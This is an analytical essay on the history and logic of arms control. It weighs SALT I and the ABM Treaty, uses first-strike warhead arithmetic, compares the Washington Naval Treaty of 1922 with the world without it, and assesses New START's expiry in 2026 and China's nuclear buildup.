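Jerome Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, described American nuclear planning in the 1960s as "damage-limiting". The United States had several times as many strategic missiles as the Soviet Union. If war came, it could fire at Soviet weapons rather than cities to reduce the damage from Soviet retaliation, and hold back a protected reserve to bargain with. The smaller Soviet force could not do this. Moscow instead threatened to hit cities in any nuclear war, and relied on that threat to prevent one.

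The United States had proposed, as the first stage of a disarmament plan, that both countries cut their strategic weapons by 30%. It would have given up more long-range missiles because it had more. Rothenberg thought the American damage-limiting strategy might survive this, but that a much deeper cut would probably leave the United States with a strategy of deterrence alone. Officials who agreed about the missiles on both sides could still disagree about the deeper cut. An official who wanted to limit the damage of a war would see its effect on strategy as a loss, while one who thought that American plans to destroy Soviet missiles made Moscow more likely to fire early would see it as a gain.

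Schelling and Halperin's three objectives can conflict, so they do not settle such a dispute. A missile defence that works will save lives if war comes. It may also weaken the other side's power to retaliate, which makes war more likely, and it costs a great deal. If a defence would halve the deaths in a nuclear war, then judged by expected deaths alone, it is worth having unless it more than doubles the chance of war. Nobody in 1969 could estimate either effect with confidence, so people relied on their beliefs about what causes wars.

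The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, that if the main point of arms control is to make war less likely, a theory of it must rest on a theory of why wars happen. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) applies this to the SALT debate. People who think certain weapons cause wars, by rewarding whoever fires first, want limits that promote stability, while those who blame certain governments seek advantage through limits that keep those governments weaker. Seeking advantage need not be cynical, since an American lead protected the peace if the Soviet Union was the likelier aggressor.

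General Dale Smith, an adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had made a similar case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Arms-Control Doctrine Can Affect U.S. Strategy* (1962). He thought it a mistake to call bombers "destabilizing" because whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on who holds it, as with a revolver held by a thief or a policeman. He argued that deterrence was less likely to fail if the United States had a better chance of winning, and pointed out that American bombers had dominated from 1945 to 1957 without provoking the Soviet Union. But his own account includes Soviet challenges over Berlin and Korea in those years, so American superiority had not deterred everything. The period is also a poor test of the fear of surprise attack, because for most of it the Soviet Union could do little damage to bombers based in the United States.

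### What the two agreements limited

Article I of the ABM Treaty (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) forbade each party to defend its country's territory against missiles or to build a base for such a defence. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty still allowed each side to defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each site. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. In 1974 the two governments agreed to allow only one site each, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*.

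The freeze, formally the Interim Agreement on Strategic Offensive Arms, covered launchers, meaning silos and submarine missile tubes. *What History Can Teach* (James Cameron, 2020) puts the limits at about 1,050 land-based launchers for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and at 656 and 740 launchers at sea. The sea limits could rise to 710 and 950 if the two sides dismantled older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 independently targeted warheads on its missiles when the freeze expired in 1977, and argued that this lead made up for the Soviet margin in launchers.

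### Why leave cities undefended?

The case for a government promising not to defend its own people against missiles rests on what happens after a first strike. Suppose a country can stop 150 missiles and its enemy has 1,000. If the enemy launches them all, 850 get through and the defence has achieved almost nothing. But if the country strikes first and destroys 800 missiles in their silos, the enemy can reply with only 200, of which 50 get through. The defence is therefore far more useful to whichever side attacks first. If both sides have one, each knows that the other has more to gain by going first.

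By this reasoning, defending silos is quite different from defending cities. Silo defences help a country's missiles survive to retaliate, so someone who wants stability can welcome them. The treaty limited silo defences too, because their radars and interceptors might become the start of a national defence.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) makes a second argument, that when one country builds a defence, its rival has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. Critics think this account of the arms race is too mechanical. An essay republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) says that arms race theorists concentrated far too heavily on supposed interactions between the two sides. The former American official Eric Edelman, in CSBA's *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), says that close study of the Cold War also shows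 the influence of national history, rival bureaucracies and the doctrines of each armed service. The critics are probably right that governments often build weapons for domestic reasons. But the argument from first strikes does not depend on any theory of arms races, only on the assumption that a defence can cope better with a small, damaged force than with a large, intact one.

### How the advocates of advantage came to support the treaty

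President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had wanted a treaty on defences because an ABM race would be expensive and, in their view, futile. Nixon had promised voters to restore American superiority. Maurer writes that Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that any such system would upset the balance, and wanted to ban ABMs as soon as possible.

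The Senate nearly stopped Safeguard in August 1969, when it split 50–50 on the first phase and Vice President Agnew cast the deciding vote. By that autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would pay for two sites and no more. They began to favour a strict treaty, which would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would allow the United States. A low limit now served the same aim they had held before. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites a side, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once.

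That summer senators seemed willing to fund more sites after all, if the sites protected missile fields in the Midwest. Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department pressed for a treaty giving the United States four sites to the Soviet Union's one. The American delegation later reduced the demand to two for one. Next the department proposed putting interceptors beside each American silo, thousands in all, while the Soviets kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw that the Soviets would never agree, and settled for equality.

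In a 1969 memo, Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

The treaty also gave Laird and Packard something, because it let the United States keep a working site, test components at agreed ranges and continue research into more advanced systems. Advocates of stability had preferred a complete ban, partly because it would be easier to verify if any test were a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating in order to keep developing the technology. Like-minded officials also insisted on a clause that let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Gerard Smith could therefore regard the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous weapon, while Laird could regard it as a way to hold back Soviet deployments until American technology and politics were ready.

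Two governments cannot both be ahead, but they can both sign a treaty if their forecasts differ and each expects to come out ahead. Maurer also suggests that a treaty may give each side an advantage in a different area, and that one side may be fooled. Such agreements are fragile because at least one side will eventually turn out to be wrong.

### Launchers and warheads

The interim agreement counted launchers but not the warheads on each missile. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys the missile inside with probability 0.8. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires one missile at each silo uses up all 1,000 of his own and leaves the enemy with 200 on average.

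If every missile instead carries three warheads, each able to hit a different target, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo, using 2,000 warheads, or 667 missiles. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 40 enemy missiles are left, while the attacker still has 333. Striking first has become attractive even though neither side has added a launcher.

In general, let each missile carry *m* warheads, let each warhead destroy its target with probability *p*, and let the attacker aim *k* warheads at each silo. For every missile he fires, he destroys on average

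*m*[1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*] / *k*

enemy missiles. With one warhead per missile this can never exceed 1, however accurate the missiles become. In the first case above it is 0.8, and in the second it is 1.44. Once it passes 1, the attacker destroys more missiles than he spends.

Reducing launchers without limiting warheads does not help either. The table adds two smaller forces. In the last row, each side has cut its missiles by two-thirds but has about as many warheads as in the first row.

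| Missiles on each side | Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the defender has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 667 | 40 | 333 |
| 500 | 3 | 333 | 20 | 167 |
| 333 | 3 | 222 | 13 | 111 |

The last row also shows that a ceiling on total warheads is not enough, because stability depends on how many warheads the attacker has for each target he must destroy. A force of a thousand warheads is fairly safe if they are spread across a thousand missiles but dangerous if they are on only 333. A treaty meant to promote stability should therefore discourage putting multiple warheads on missiles in fixed silos, even if each side ends up with more missiles.

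The calculation overstates the attacker's advantage in some ways. It treats two warheads aimed at one silo as independent, though a guidance fault could make both miss, and the first explosion could destroy the second warhead. The defender might also launch his missiles before the attack arrived. Above all, the calculation leaves out submarines and bombers. A Soviet leader who destroyed every American silo would still have faced hundreds of missiles at sea.

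In his 1983 Time article *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger conceded that although the rough balance of launchers in SALT I had made surprise attack much less likely, multiple warheads were bound to restore the attacker's advantage, even between equal forces. He thought a freeze would only preserve a precarious situation.

Someone who wanted an American advantage could also have welcomed the same figures in 1972. The limit on launchers restrained the Soviet Union where it was growing fastest, but it did not restrict independently targeted warheads, which only the United States was then deploying on its missiles. Laird made his support conditional on further improvements to American forces, and the administration kept developing the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber.

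The lead that the United States gained by leaving multiple warheads out of the 1972 agreement lasted a few years, and then its own silos became vulnerable. *Reflections The SALT Process* reports that during hearings on SALT II, the successor agreement, the administration presented the two countries' ability to destroy missile silos as about equal, with the Soviets slightly ahead, and expected both capabilities to roughly triple by 1990. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official who testified at the hearings, called the ABM Treaty a substantial success but said that SALT I had essentially failed to reduce offensive weapons.

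### Jackson, Nitze and the demand for equality

Senator Henry Jackson of Washington had supported Nixon but thought the president had given away too much. His case was easy to follow because the launcher totals gave the Soviet Union half again as many land-based missiles as the United States. In 1972 Congress adopted Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

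A rule of equal numbers is simple to state and a senator can check it, but equal limits can have unequal effects, as Rothenberg warned in 1967. Weapons work in combination, so a cut that leaves one country with a sensible mixture may ruin another's. Negotiators might have to treat two countries differently to weaken them equally. By the same reasoning, the unequal launcher totals of 1972 do not prove that the United States did badly.

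Jackson's argument about the effect on allies was better. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the promise was easier to believe when America was clearly ahead. Nixon already doubted the promise in private. Cameron quotes him as saying, shortly before the Moscow summit, that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. If West Germany had concluded the same, it might have sought nuclear weapons of its own or an understanding with Moscow.

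Cameron argues that this explains much that looks foolish from the standpoint of stability. By continuing to improve its weapons, the United States reassured its allies, which gave them less reason to build their own. On this view, American arms control served a strategy of preserving the existing distribution of power, and crisis stability was only part of that strategy. The argument is persuasive about what officials wanted but weaker as a defence of particular weapons, since a new warhead might reassure a German chancellor and also bring the 40-missile case closer. Cameron accepts that the technological race brought the instabilities Schelling feared, but judges the wider settlement worth them.

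Paul Nitze, who had served on the American SALT delegation, objected to more than the totals. In the mid-1970s he warned that the Soviet Union's large missiles would eventually carry many accurate warheads. A Soviet strike on American silos could then leave the Soviets with far more missile power than the United States. The president would still have his submarines, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. He could only attack cities, and the Soviets would destroy American cities in return. Nitze feared that a president who understood this would give way in a crisis before anyone fired.

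This is the second row of the table, with the Soviet Union as the attacker. Nitze's arithmetic was sound, but few Soviet leaders would attack if it meant betting their country that an American president who had just lost 1,000 missiles, and very many citizens, would not retaliate. Nitze's argument would also hold if the Soviets only behaved more boldly because they thought they could, and that is much harder to rule out.

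Critics also blamed the timing. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, argues that Nixon and Kissinger rushed to reach an interim agreement before the November 1972 election and so lost the chance to negotiate after Nixon's re-election.

### Brodie on cost, Schelling on counting

In 1976 Bernard Brodie reached a third verdict on SALT I by reordering the objectives of arms control. He held that they should be consistent with one another, worth achieving and at least partly achievable. *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018) recounts that he thought war between the superpowers was already extremely unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds. He also thought that only very low numbers of weapons would make such a war much less destructive. That left saving money, the objective he had most sympathy with.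 The ABM Treaty was his prime example because it spared taxpayers an expensive system that did not work well.

Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk account, objects that treaties usually led to more spending. Presidents won senators' votes by backing new weapons, and both governments spent heavily to exploit or offset whatever a treaty left unrestricted. Nixon's weapons programmes after the Moscow summit fit this description. Krepon allows that the ABM Treaty was an exception, but he thinks no saving is worth much if nuclear war follows. He also calls Brodie's estimate of the odds of nuclear war contestable, especially during crises. Brodie's order of priorities makes sense only if that estimate was right, since even a small cut in a serious risk of nuclear war would be worth a great deal of money.

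Schelling also admired the ABM Treaty, but for its effect on deterrence. In a winter 1985–86 *Foreign Affairs* article, quoted at length in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), he called it "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". He thought the later proposals on offensive weapons were mostly mindless. In his view, negotiators had stopped asking what kind of weapon they were limiting and were just counting weapons, while governments wanted to match whatever the enemy had, whether or not it was worth having. He complained that nobody ever gave a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, except to save money.

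He thought negotiators had neglected warheads per target, accuracy, readiness, speed of delivery and whether a weapon could be recalled. The first two account for the damage in the missile exchange. He wanted each side to have retaliatory weapons that were "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption", to show some restraint in choosing targets, and to have some way of ending a war.

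Krepon agrees with most of this but defends counting weapons, because he thinks falling totals help preserve the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by showing other countries that the nuclear powers are moving in the right direction. A government may reasonably want smaller numbers for diplomatic reasons, but it should say so and check separately that the smaller force is not easier to destroy.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

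No government invoked the exit clause for nearly thirty years. By the 1980s the treaty had gained support its negotiators had not expected from advocates of disarmament, who valued it because countries that knew their missiles would get through could keep fewer of them. Then in August 1998 North Korea tested a Taepodong-1 missile, and American officials began to worry about small arsenals held by governments they thought deterrence might not restrain. Edelman recounts the Clinton administration's failed attempt to amend the treaty to permit a limited defence. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Days later, work began on a test site in Alaska, part of a programme that Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* puts at $64 billion.

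Advocates of stability saw the withdrawal as a betrayal of the treaty. Maurer suggests that it was also the natural end of Laird's plan, since the United States had held back Soviet defences for three decades while improving its own technology. There is some truth in this, though it makes the plan look tidier than it was. Bush withdrew to seek protection against countries with a handful of missiles, whereas Laird had wanted an edge over the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

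Supporters of the treaty had argued that limits on defences made cuts in offensive forces possible, but the cuts continued at first after the American withdrawal. In 2002 Russia and the United States quickly agreed to go down to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each, and New START later set a lower limit. Edelman credits the goodwill that remained between the two governments. That goodwill is also a reason not to draw broad conclusions from the episode, because a Russia that expected no war with America had little need to worry about American interceptors. It had more reason to worry as relations soured, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new kinds of nuclear weapon as an answer to American missile defence. It is impossible to know whether he would have built them anyway.

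The earlier arithmetic helps to explain why Russian officials minded a defence designed for North Korea. A few dozen interceptors would make almost no difference to an attack by 2,000 warheads, but they could matter a great deal if an American first strike had cut Russia's force to 40 missiles. A Russian planner has no reason to trust the United States never to strike first, though an American who does will find the worry absurd. The planner will ask how many of Russia's missiles could survive, and how many interceptors the United States could add now that no treaty limits them.

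## Comparing an agreement with the world without it: the Washington Naval Treaty and New START

Once a government knows what it wants a limit to achieve, it can ask the first of Bowie's two questions, which is how the agreement would serve it if everyone complied, compared with having no agreement. The second half of that comparison is guesswork, because if the agreement goes ahead, nobody can count the ships or missiles that each side would have built without it. An official has to estimate what every government would have ordered and, where a legislature controls the money, what the legislature would have funded.

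### The terms of 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships against one another, though all three had fought on the same side in the First World War. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited them to a conference in Washington and opened it on 12 November by naming the ships he wanted each of them to scrap, starting with his own country's. Five governments signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, at 525,000 for the United States and for Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years. (Cruisers had a size limit but no limit on total tonnage, so the admirals competed in those instead.)

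Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than 60%. Its planners estimated that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage if Japan had 70%, which was too little, but 1.67 times if it had 60%, which was enough. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if pressed, so Hughes held firm. In return, Japan got a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The ban covered Guam and the Philippines for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa and several smaller island groups for Japan, but not Hawaii or Singapore.

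The ban on bases mattered because a fleet loses strength as it moves away from its bases. As a rule of thumb, naval officers of the time put the loss at 10% for every thousand miles. Manila is about 4,800 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor, so an American fleet rated at 10 would arrive at about 5.2, weaker than a Japanese fleet of 6 with bases nearby. From a developed base at Guam, about 1,500 miles from Manila, it would arrive at 8.5, stronger than even a Japanese fleet of 7. By this crude arithmetic, the ban helped Japan more than a fleet 70% the size of the American one, rather than 60%, would have.

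### The planned fleet and the fleet Congress would have funded

Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. By the time of the conference one battleship was finished, and Hughes told the delegates that the United States had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. The Navy later turned two of the hulls into aircraft carriers for a little over $40 million each. If the fifteen had cost about $40 million apiece as warships, the total would have been $600 million, leaving roughly $270 million to spend over several years. The United States could afford that, having lent its wartime allies billions. The fleet would also have needed crews, docks and, before long, bigger ships, since Britain had just ordered four battlecruisers larger than anything in the American programme.

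Critics of the treaty compared it with the fleet the United States had planned to build. Dudley Knox, a naval officer and historian, complained in *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* (1922) that the country had surrendered naval supremacy that was within its reach, along with the bases it needed to defend the Philippines. Others, including the historian Thomas Buckley in *The United States and the Washington Conference* (1970), judge the treaty more favorably because the United States gave up ships and bases that Congress was unlikely to pay for.

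In 1919 a proposal for a second shipbuilding programme as large as the first made no progress in Congress. In 1921 Senator William Borah's call for a naval agreement with Britain and Japan passed the Senate by 74 votes to none and the House by 332 to 4. But Congress also kept funding the unfinished ships that year, so it would not necessarily have abandoned them all without a treaty.

The tonnages in Hughes's opening speech show how much depends on this. His plan would have left the United States with about 501,000 tons of capital ships and Japan with 300,000. It would have scrapped 618,000 tons under construction for the United States and 289,000 for Japan. (The final bargain let Japan keep the nearly finished *Mutsu* and let the United States finish two of its ships, with little effect on the ratio.) The table shows what would have happened if each country had instead completed some share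 of its unfinished tonnage.

| Share America completes | Share Japan completes | American tonnage | Japanese tonnage | Japan as a percentage of America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Hughes's plan) | None | 501,000 | 300,000 | 60% |
| All | All | 1,119,000 | 589,000 | 53% |
| Half | Half | 810,000 | 444,000 | 55% |
| Half | All | 810,000 | 589,000 | 73% |
| A quarter | Half | 655,000 | 444,000 | 68% |

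Let *x* be the share that Congress funds and *y* the share that Japan's parliament, the Diet, funds. Japan starts at 60% of the American total, so it ends above 60% only if the tonnage it adds is more than 60% of what America adds:

289,000*y* > 0.6 × 618,000*x*, or roughly *x* < 0.78*y*.

Without the treaty, Congress would have had to fund at least 78% of the American programme for the United States to do as well as it did under the treaty if Japan had finished all the ships counted here, or at least 39% if Japan had finished half. The calculation leaves out eight more capital ships that Japan had planned but not started. Including them would raise the share Congress had to fund.

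Congress's later conduct suggests that *x* would have been low. It kept the Navy below the treaty's limits for more than a decade and did not authorise enough ships to reach them until 1934. Knox's side can answer that the treaty encouraged this complacency by persuading voters that the problem was solved. If so, the low spending of the 1920s is weak evidence of what Congress would have done without the treaty. That objection does not apply to the votes of 1921, which took place before the treaty existed.

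The value of *y* is just as uncertain. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, did not believe the country could sustain that spending. According to Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), Katō reasoned that Japan would have to borrow to fight a war and that only the United States could lend it enough, so a war with the United States was out of the question. Katō feared that Congress would fund the full American building program, while Hughes had reason to fear that it would fund very little of it, so each could honestly report home that his country had done better than it would have done without a treaty.

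On the whole, the defenders have a slightly better case about ships. It is only slightly better because, without the treaty, Congress would probably have finished the ships that were nearly complete, and Japan might have run short of money. Their case about bases is stronger. Hughes recalled that Senators Lodge and Underwood, his fellow delegates, had told him Congress would never pay to fortify Guam and the Philippines. The ban lapsed at the end of 1936, yet in February 1939, with Japan at war in China, the House of Representatives still refused to spend $5 million on Guam's harbour. Japan was much more willing to spend on its islands, so it had given up more than it appears from a map.

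The ban also had an effect that neither Knox nor Hughes foresaw. John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation* (2008) argues that American officers lost any hope of bases in the western Pacific, so they designed a fleet that could do without them, with long-range ships and floating docks. A baseline that changes only the ship totals will miss consequences like this.

### Japan leaves

Opposition to the ratio grew in the Japanese navy, particularly after the London treaty of 1930 extended a similar ratio to heavy cruisers. Katō Kanji, an admiral unrelated to the navy minister, led the opposition and had argued for 70% at Washington. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired two years later.

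Whether Japan gained by withdrawing from the treaty depends on when one measures. By December 1941 it had about 70% of American naval tonnage, the figure it had wanted twenty years earlier. But in July 1940 Congress had authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act, and the Japanese naval staff expected its 70% to fall to about 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. That forecast gave Japanese officers a reason to fight soon if they were going to fight at all. Katō Tomosaburō had understood what would happen without a treaty better than the officers who overturned his policy. They foresaw how much Japan would build but underestimated how much America would build in response.

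### What New START limited

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in Prague in April 2010, shows how a baseline can shift during the life of an agreement. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), each country was limited to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Warheads in storage did not count, and every bomber counted as carrying one warhead, even if it carried more. In an essay for CSBA, Eric Edelman complains that this rule allowed both sides to add weapons while the official total stayed the same.

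The treaty also gave each government information about the other. Before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026). Inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to them, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. Russia last declared 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers, for September 2022, and the United States last declared 1,419 on 662, for March 2023.

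Since then outsiders have had to estimate. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,796 in March 2026. The estimate includes about 200 weapons kept at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently, so it does not mean that Russia had added 250 warheads since its last declaration. The remaining 1,596, on missiles, are slightly above the old limit, although Kristensen and colleagues think Russia has probably stayed within it. The State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but a difference of that size is too small for anyone outside Russia to confirm or rule out without inspections.

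### Renewal or release

New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Supporters and critics of the 2021 extension compared it with different alternatives. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes serious concern beforehand that the treaty would lapse, and compared with a lapse, five more years of limits looked good. According to Edelman, some experts had instead wanted a shorter extension, on condition that Russia negotiate in good faith about further limits, including on its shorter-range weapons. Edelman also quotes Senator Mitch McConnell, who complained that President Biden had given away the full five years without getting anything in return and so lost leverage in future negotiations.

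In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired. It expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), and an American official then rejected the offer. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the single permitted extension had already been used (DiNanno (2026), *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). So the full treaty, with its inspections, was no longer available, and Washington could choose between informal limits that it could not inspect and no limits.

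DiNanno argued that even a lawful extension would not have benefited the United States, because a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (quoted in Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). The treaty left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and all of China's weapons. Schneider adds in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) that Russia had been violating the treaty for years and that Putin's offer contained no verification.

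Schneider's complaint would be a good reason to prefer a treaty with inspections, but nobody was offering one, and refusing the offer did not bring the inspectors back. To show that the United States was better off refusing, he has to argue that it would have kept to the limits while Russia secretly exceeded them, and that this would have been worse than both countries being free to exceed them openly. That is possible, depending on how much Russia could have hidden.

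Supporters of continued limits made a simpler case. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) maintains that the United States could already deliver more than 1,550 warheads from a largely invulnerable force, and that a larger force would prompt Russia and China to respond. The Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* warned before the treaty expired that its end would open the way to an unrestrained arms race. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, conceded to Fox News that the treaty had shortcomings but thought the country had lost something by letting it expire.

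Without New START's limits, Russia could in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Arming bombers would take hours or days, filling submarines could take months, and refitting land-based missiles could take years. But they also estimate that Russia has only about 810 strategic warheads in storage, enough for an increase of about 45% unless it makes more. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, though several hundred of them are due to retire by 2030. Ending the limits could therefore appeal to an official who wants an American lead, even apart from any concern about China. But an official who wants stability has little reason to welcome it, since both countries would have more warheads for each target they might try to destroy.

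### China's missiles on both sides of the comparison

China had perhaps 250 warheads when New START was signed. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that in January 2026 it had about 620, and more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Most of its warheads are in storage, and Kristensen and Korda expect its stockpile to remain much smaller than those of the other two countries. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless said real arms control without China was "impossible".

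China would have these missiles whether or not Washington and Moscow limited their own, so they belong on both sides of the comparison. They are a reason to release the United States from a limit on its warheads only if it needs more warheads because of them. Let *B* be what the United States gains from Russian restraint, and *F* what it loses by not adding weapons of its own. Release is the better choice when *F* is greater than *B*, so China strengthens the case for release to the extent that it raises *F*.

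American strategy determines how far it does. Suppose China has 300 missiles in silos and the United States plans to aim two warheads at each. That takes 600 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American missiles and leaves about 770 for Russia. An official who wants to destroy enemy weapons in a war will find the old limit very tight, and *F* rises with every silo China digs. But if the United States plans only to retaliate, another Chinese silo hardly changes the number of warheads it needs. More Chinese missiles could still matter if China and Russia attacked together and destroyed more of the American force on the ground, though submarines at sea would address most of that worry. DiNanno's argument is therefore much stronger for a strategy of destroying enemy weapons than for one of retaliation, and officials who rely on it should say which strategy they have in mind.

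China's reaction to the end of New START's limits on American forces is also uncertain. China was already expanding its nuclear force while New START capped the American one, so a rise in American numbers cannot have started that expansion, though it could speed it up. The INF Treaty also restricted the United States and Russia but not China. Russia complained in 2007 that the treaty left China and others free to build a class of missiles that the two parties could not.

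Bringing in a third country makes agreement harder. Russia wants Britain and France included if China is. China has little reason to accept a limit while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out. Trump told an interviewer in November 2026 that China had answered his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

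Trump had said in February that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Giving up a modest agreement can make sense if it helps bring about a better one. If the old limits were worth *L* and a three-way treaty would be worth *T*, the refusal is justified on this ground only if *pT* > *L*, where *p* is how much refusing raised the chance of getting the three-way treaty. If that treaty would be worth five times as much as the old limits, *p* would have to be above 20%. Nothing the presidents published in Shenzhen suggests a number that high, though they agreed to talk, and Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first.

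### Deployments since February 2026

The clearest change so far is on American submarines. Under New START, each carried 20 missiles instead of the original 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Within days of the treaty's expiry, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun loading more missiles on some submarines. Twelve submarines were normally in operation, carrying about 1,000 warheads on 240 missiles, or around four per missile. At that rate, filling the four empty tubes on all twelve would add 48 missiles and nearly 200 warheads.

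Added to the totals in the March 2023 declaration, that would give the United States 710 deployed missiles and bombers and about 1,610 warheads, just over both of the old limits. Filling eight submarines would leave it just under both. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 12 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, so the Navy could load several submarines without breaking his condition. But Moscow no longer receives the data it would need to track the work.

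The Air Force has said it is ready to expand its deployed nuclear forces, but it has not announced new deployments. Its nuclear command said that, if directed, it could put more warheads on the 400 Minuteman missiles, which carry one each, and return 30 B-52 bombers to nuclear duty, according to il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. Adding warheads to the missiles would be worse for stability than returning the bombers to nuclear duty, because an enemy could destroy more warheads with each strike on a fixed silo. A Minuteman flew with two test warheads in March 2026, but the Air Force had scheduled the test years before, according to KPAX's *Air Force conducts test launch of intercontinental ballistic missile* (2026), so it is not evidence of a response to New START's expiry.

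Kristensen and colleagues found no sign that Russia was rushing to add warheads. Russia successfully tested its heavy Sarmat missile in May 2026, but that programme began long before the treaty ended. Ten months is a short time to judge warnings of an arms race, because refitting land-based missiles takes years.

### Signs of a badly chosen baseline

A comparison between an agreement and the world without it is usually wrong if it assumes that only one side would react. Katō Kanji's supporters imagined Japan free to build warships but gave too little thought to the United States being free to build them too. An American makes the same mistake by counting the warheads the United States could load after February 2026 and forgetting the 810 that Russia has in storage.

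Official plans are also a poor guide to what would happen without a treaty. The 1916 ships were backed by law and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet Congress might still have left many of them unfinished. More recently, Kristensen and Korda report that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and that the new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, will be at least four years late and cost about 81% more than planned. Anyone who used either government's timetable as the baseline would have overestimated what that government could do without a treaty. Advocates of limits make a similar mistake when they assume that the end of a treaty means a full-speed arms race, because factories and budgets also limit what governments can build.

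The comparison should also apply the same assumptions to every clause. Critics who condemn the Washington treaty for depriving the United States of both a great fleet and a fortified Guam are assuming that Congress would have paid for both, but even in 1939 the House refused to provide $5 million for Guam. Defenders who assume that Congress would have spent little should not then assume that the Diet would have paid for every Japanese ship.

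When two baselines are plausible, it helps to work out where the verdict on the agreement changes. For the 1922 treaty, it changes if Congress would have funded about 78% of the share of planned ships that Japan funded. A critic and a defender of the treaty can then argue from the records of budgets and votes. If the critic would reject the treaty even assuming that Congress funded nothing and Japan finished every ship, his objection has little to do with the balance of tonnage.

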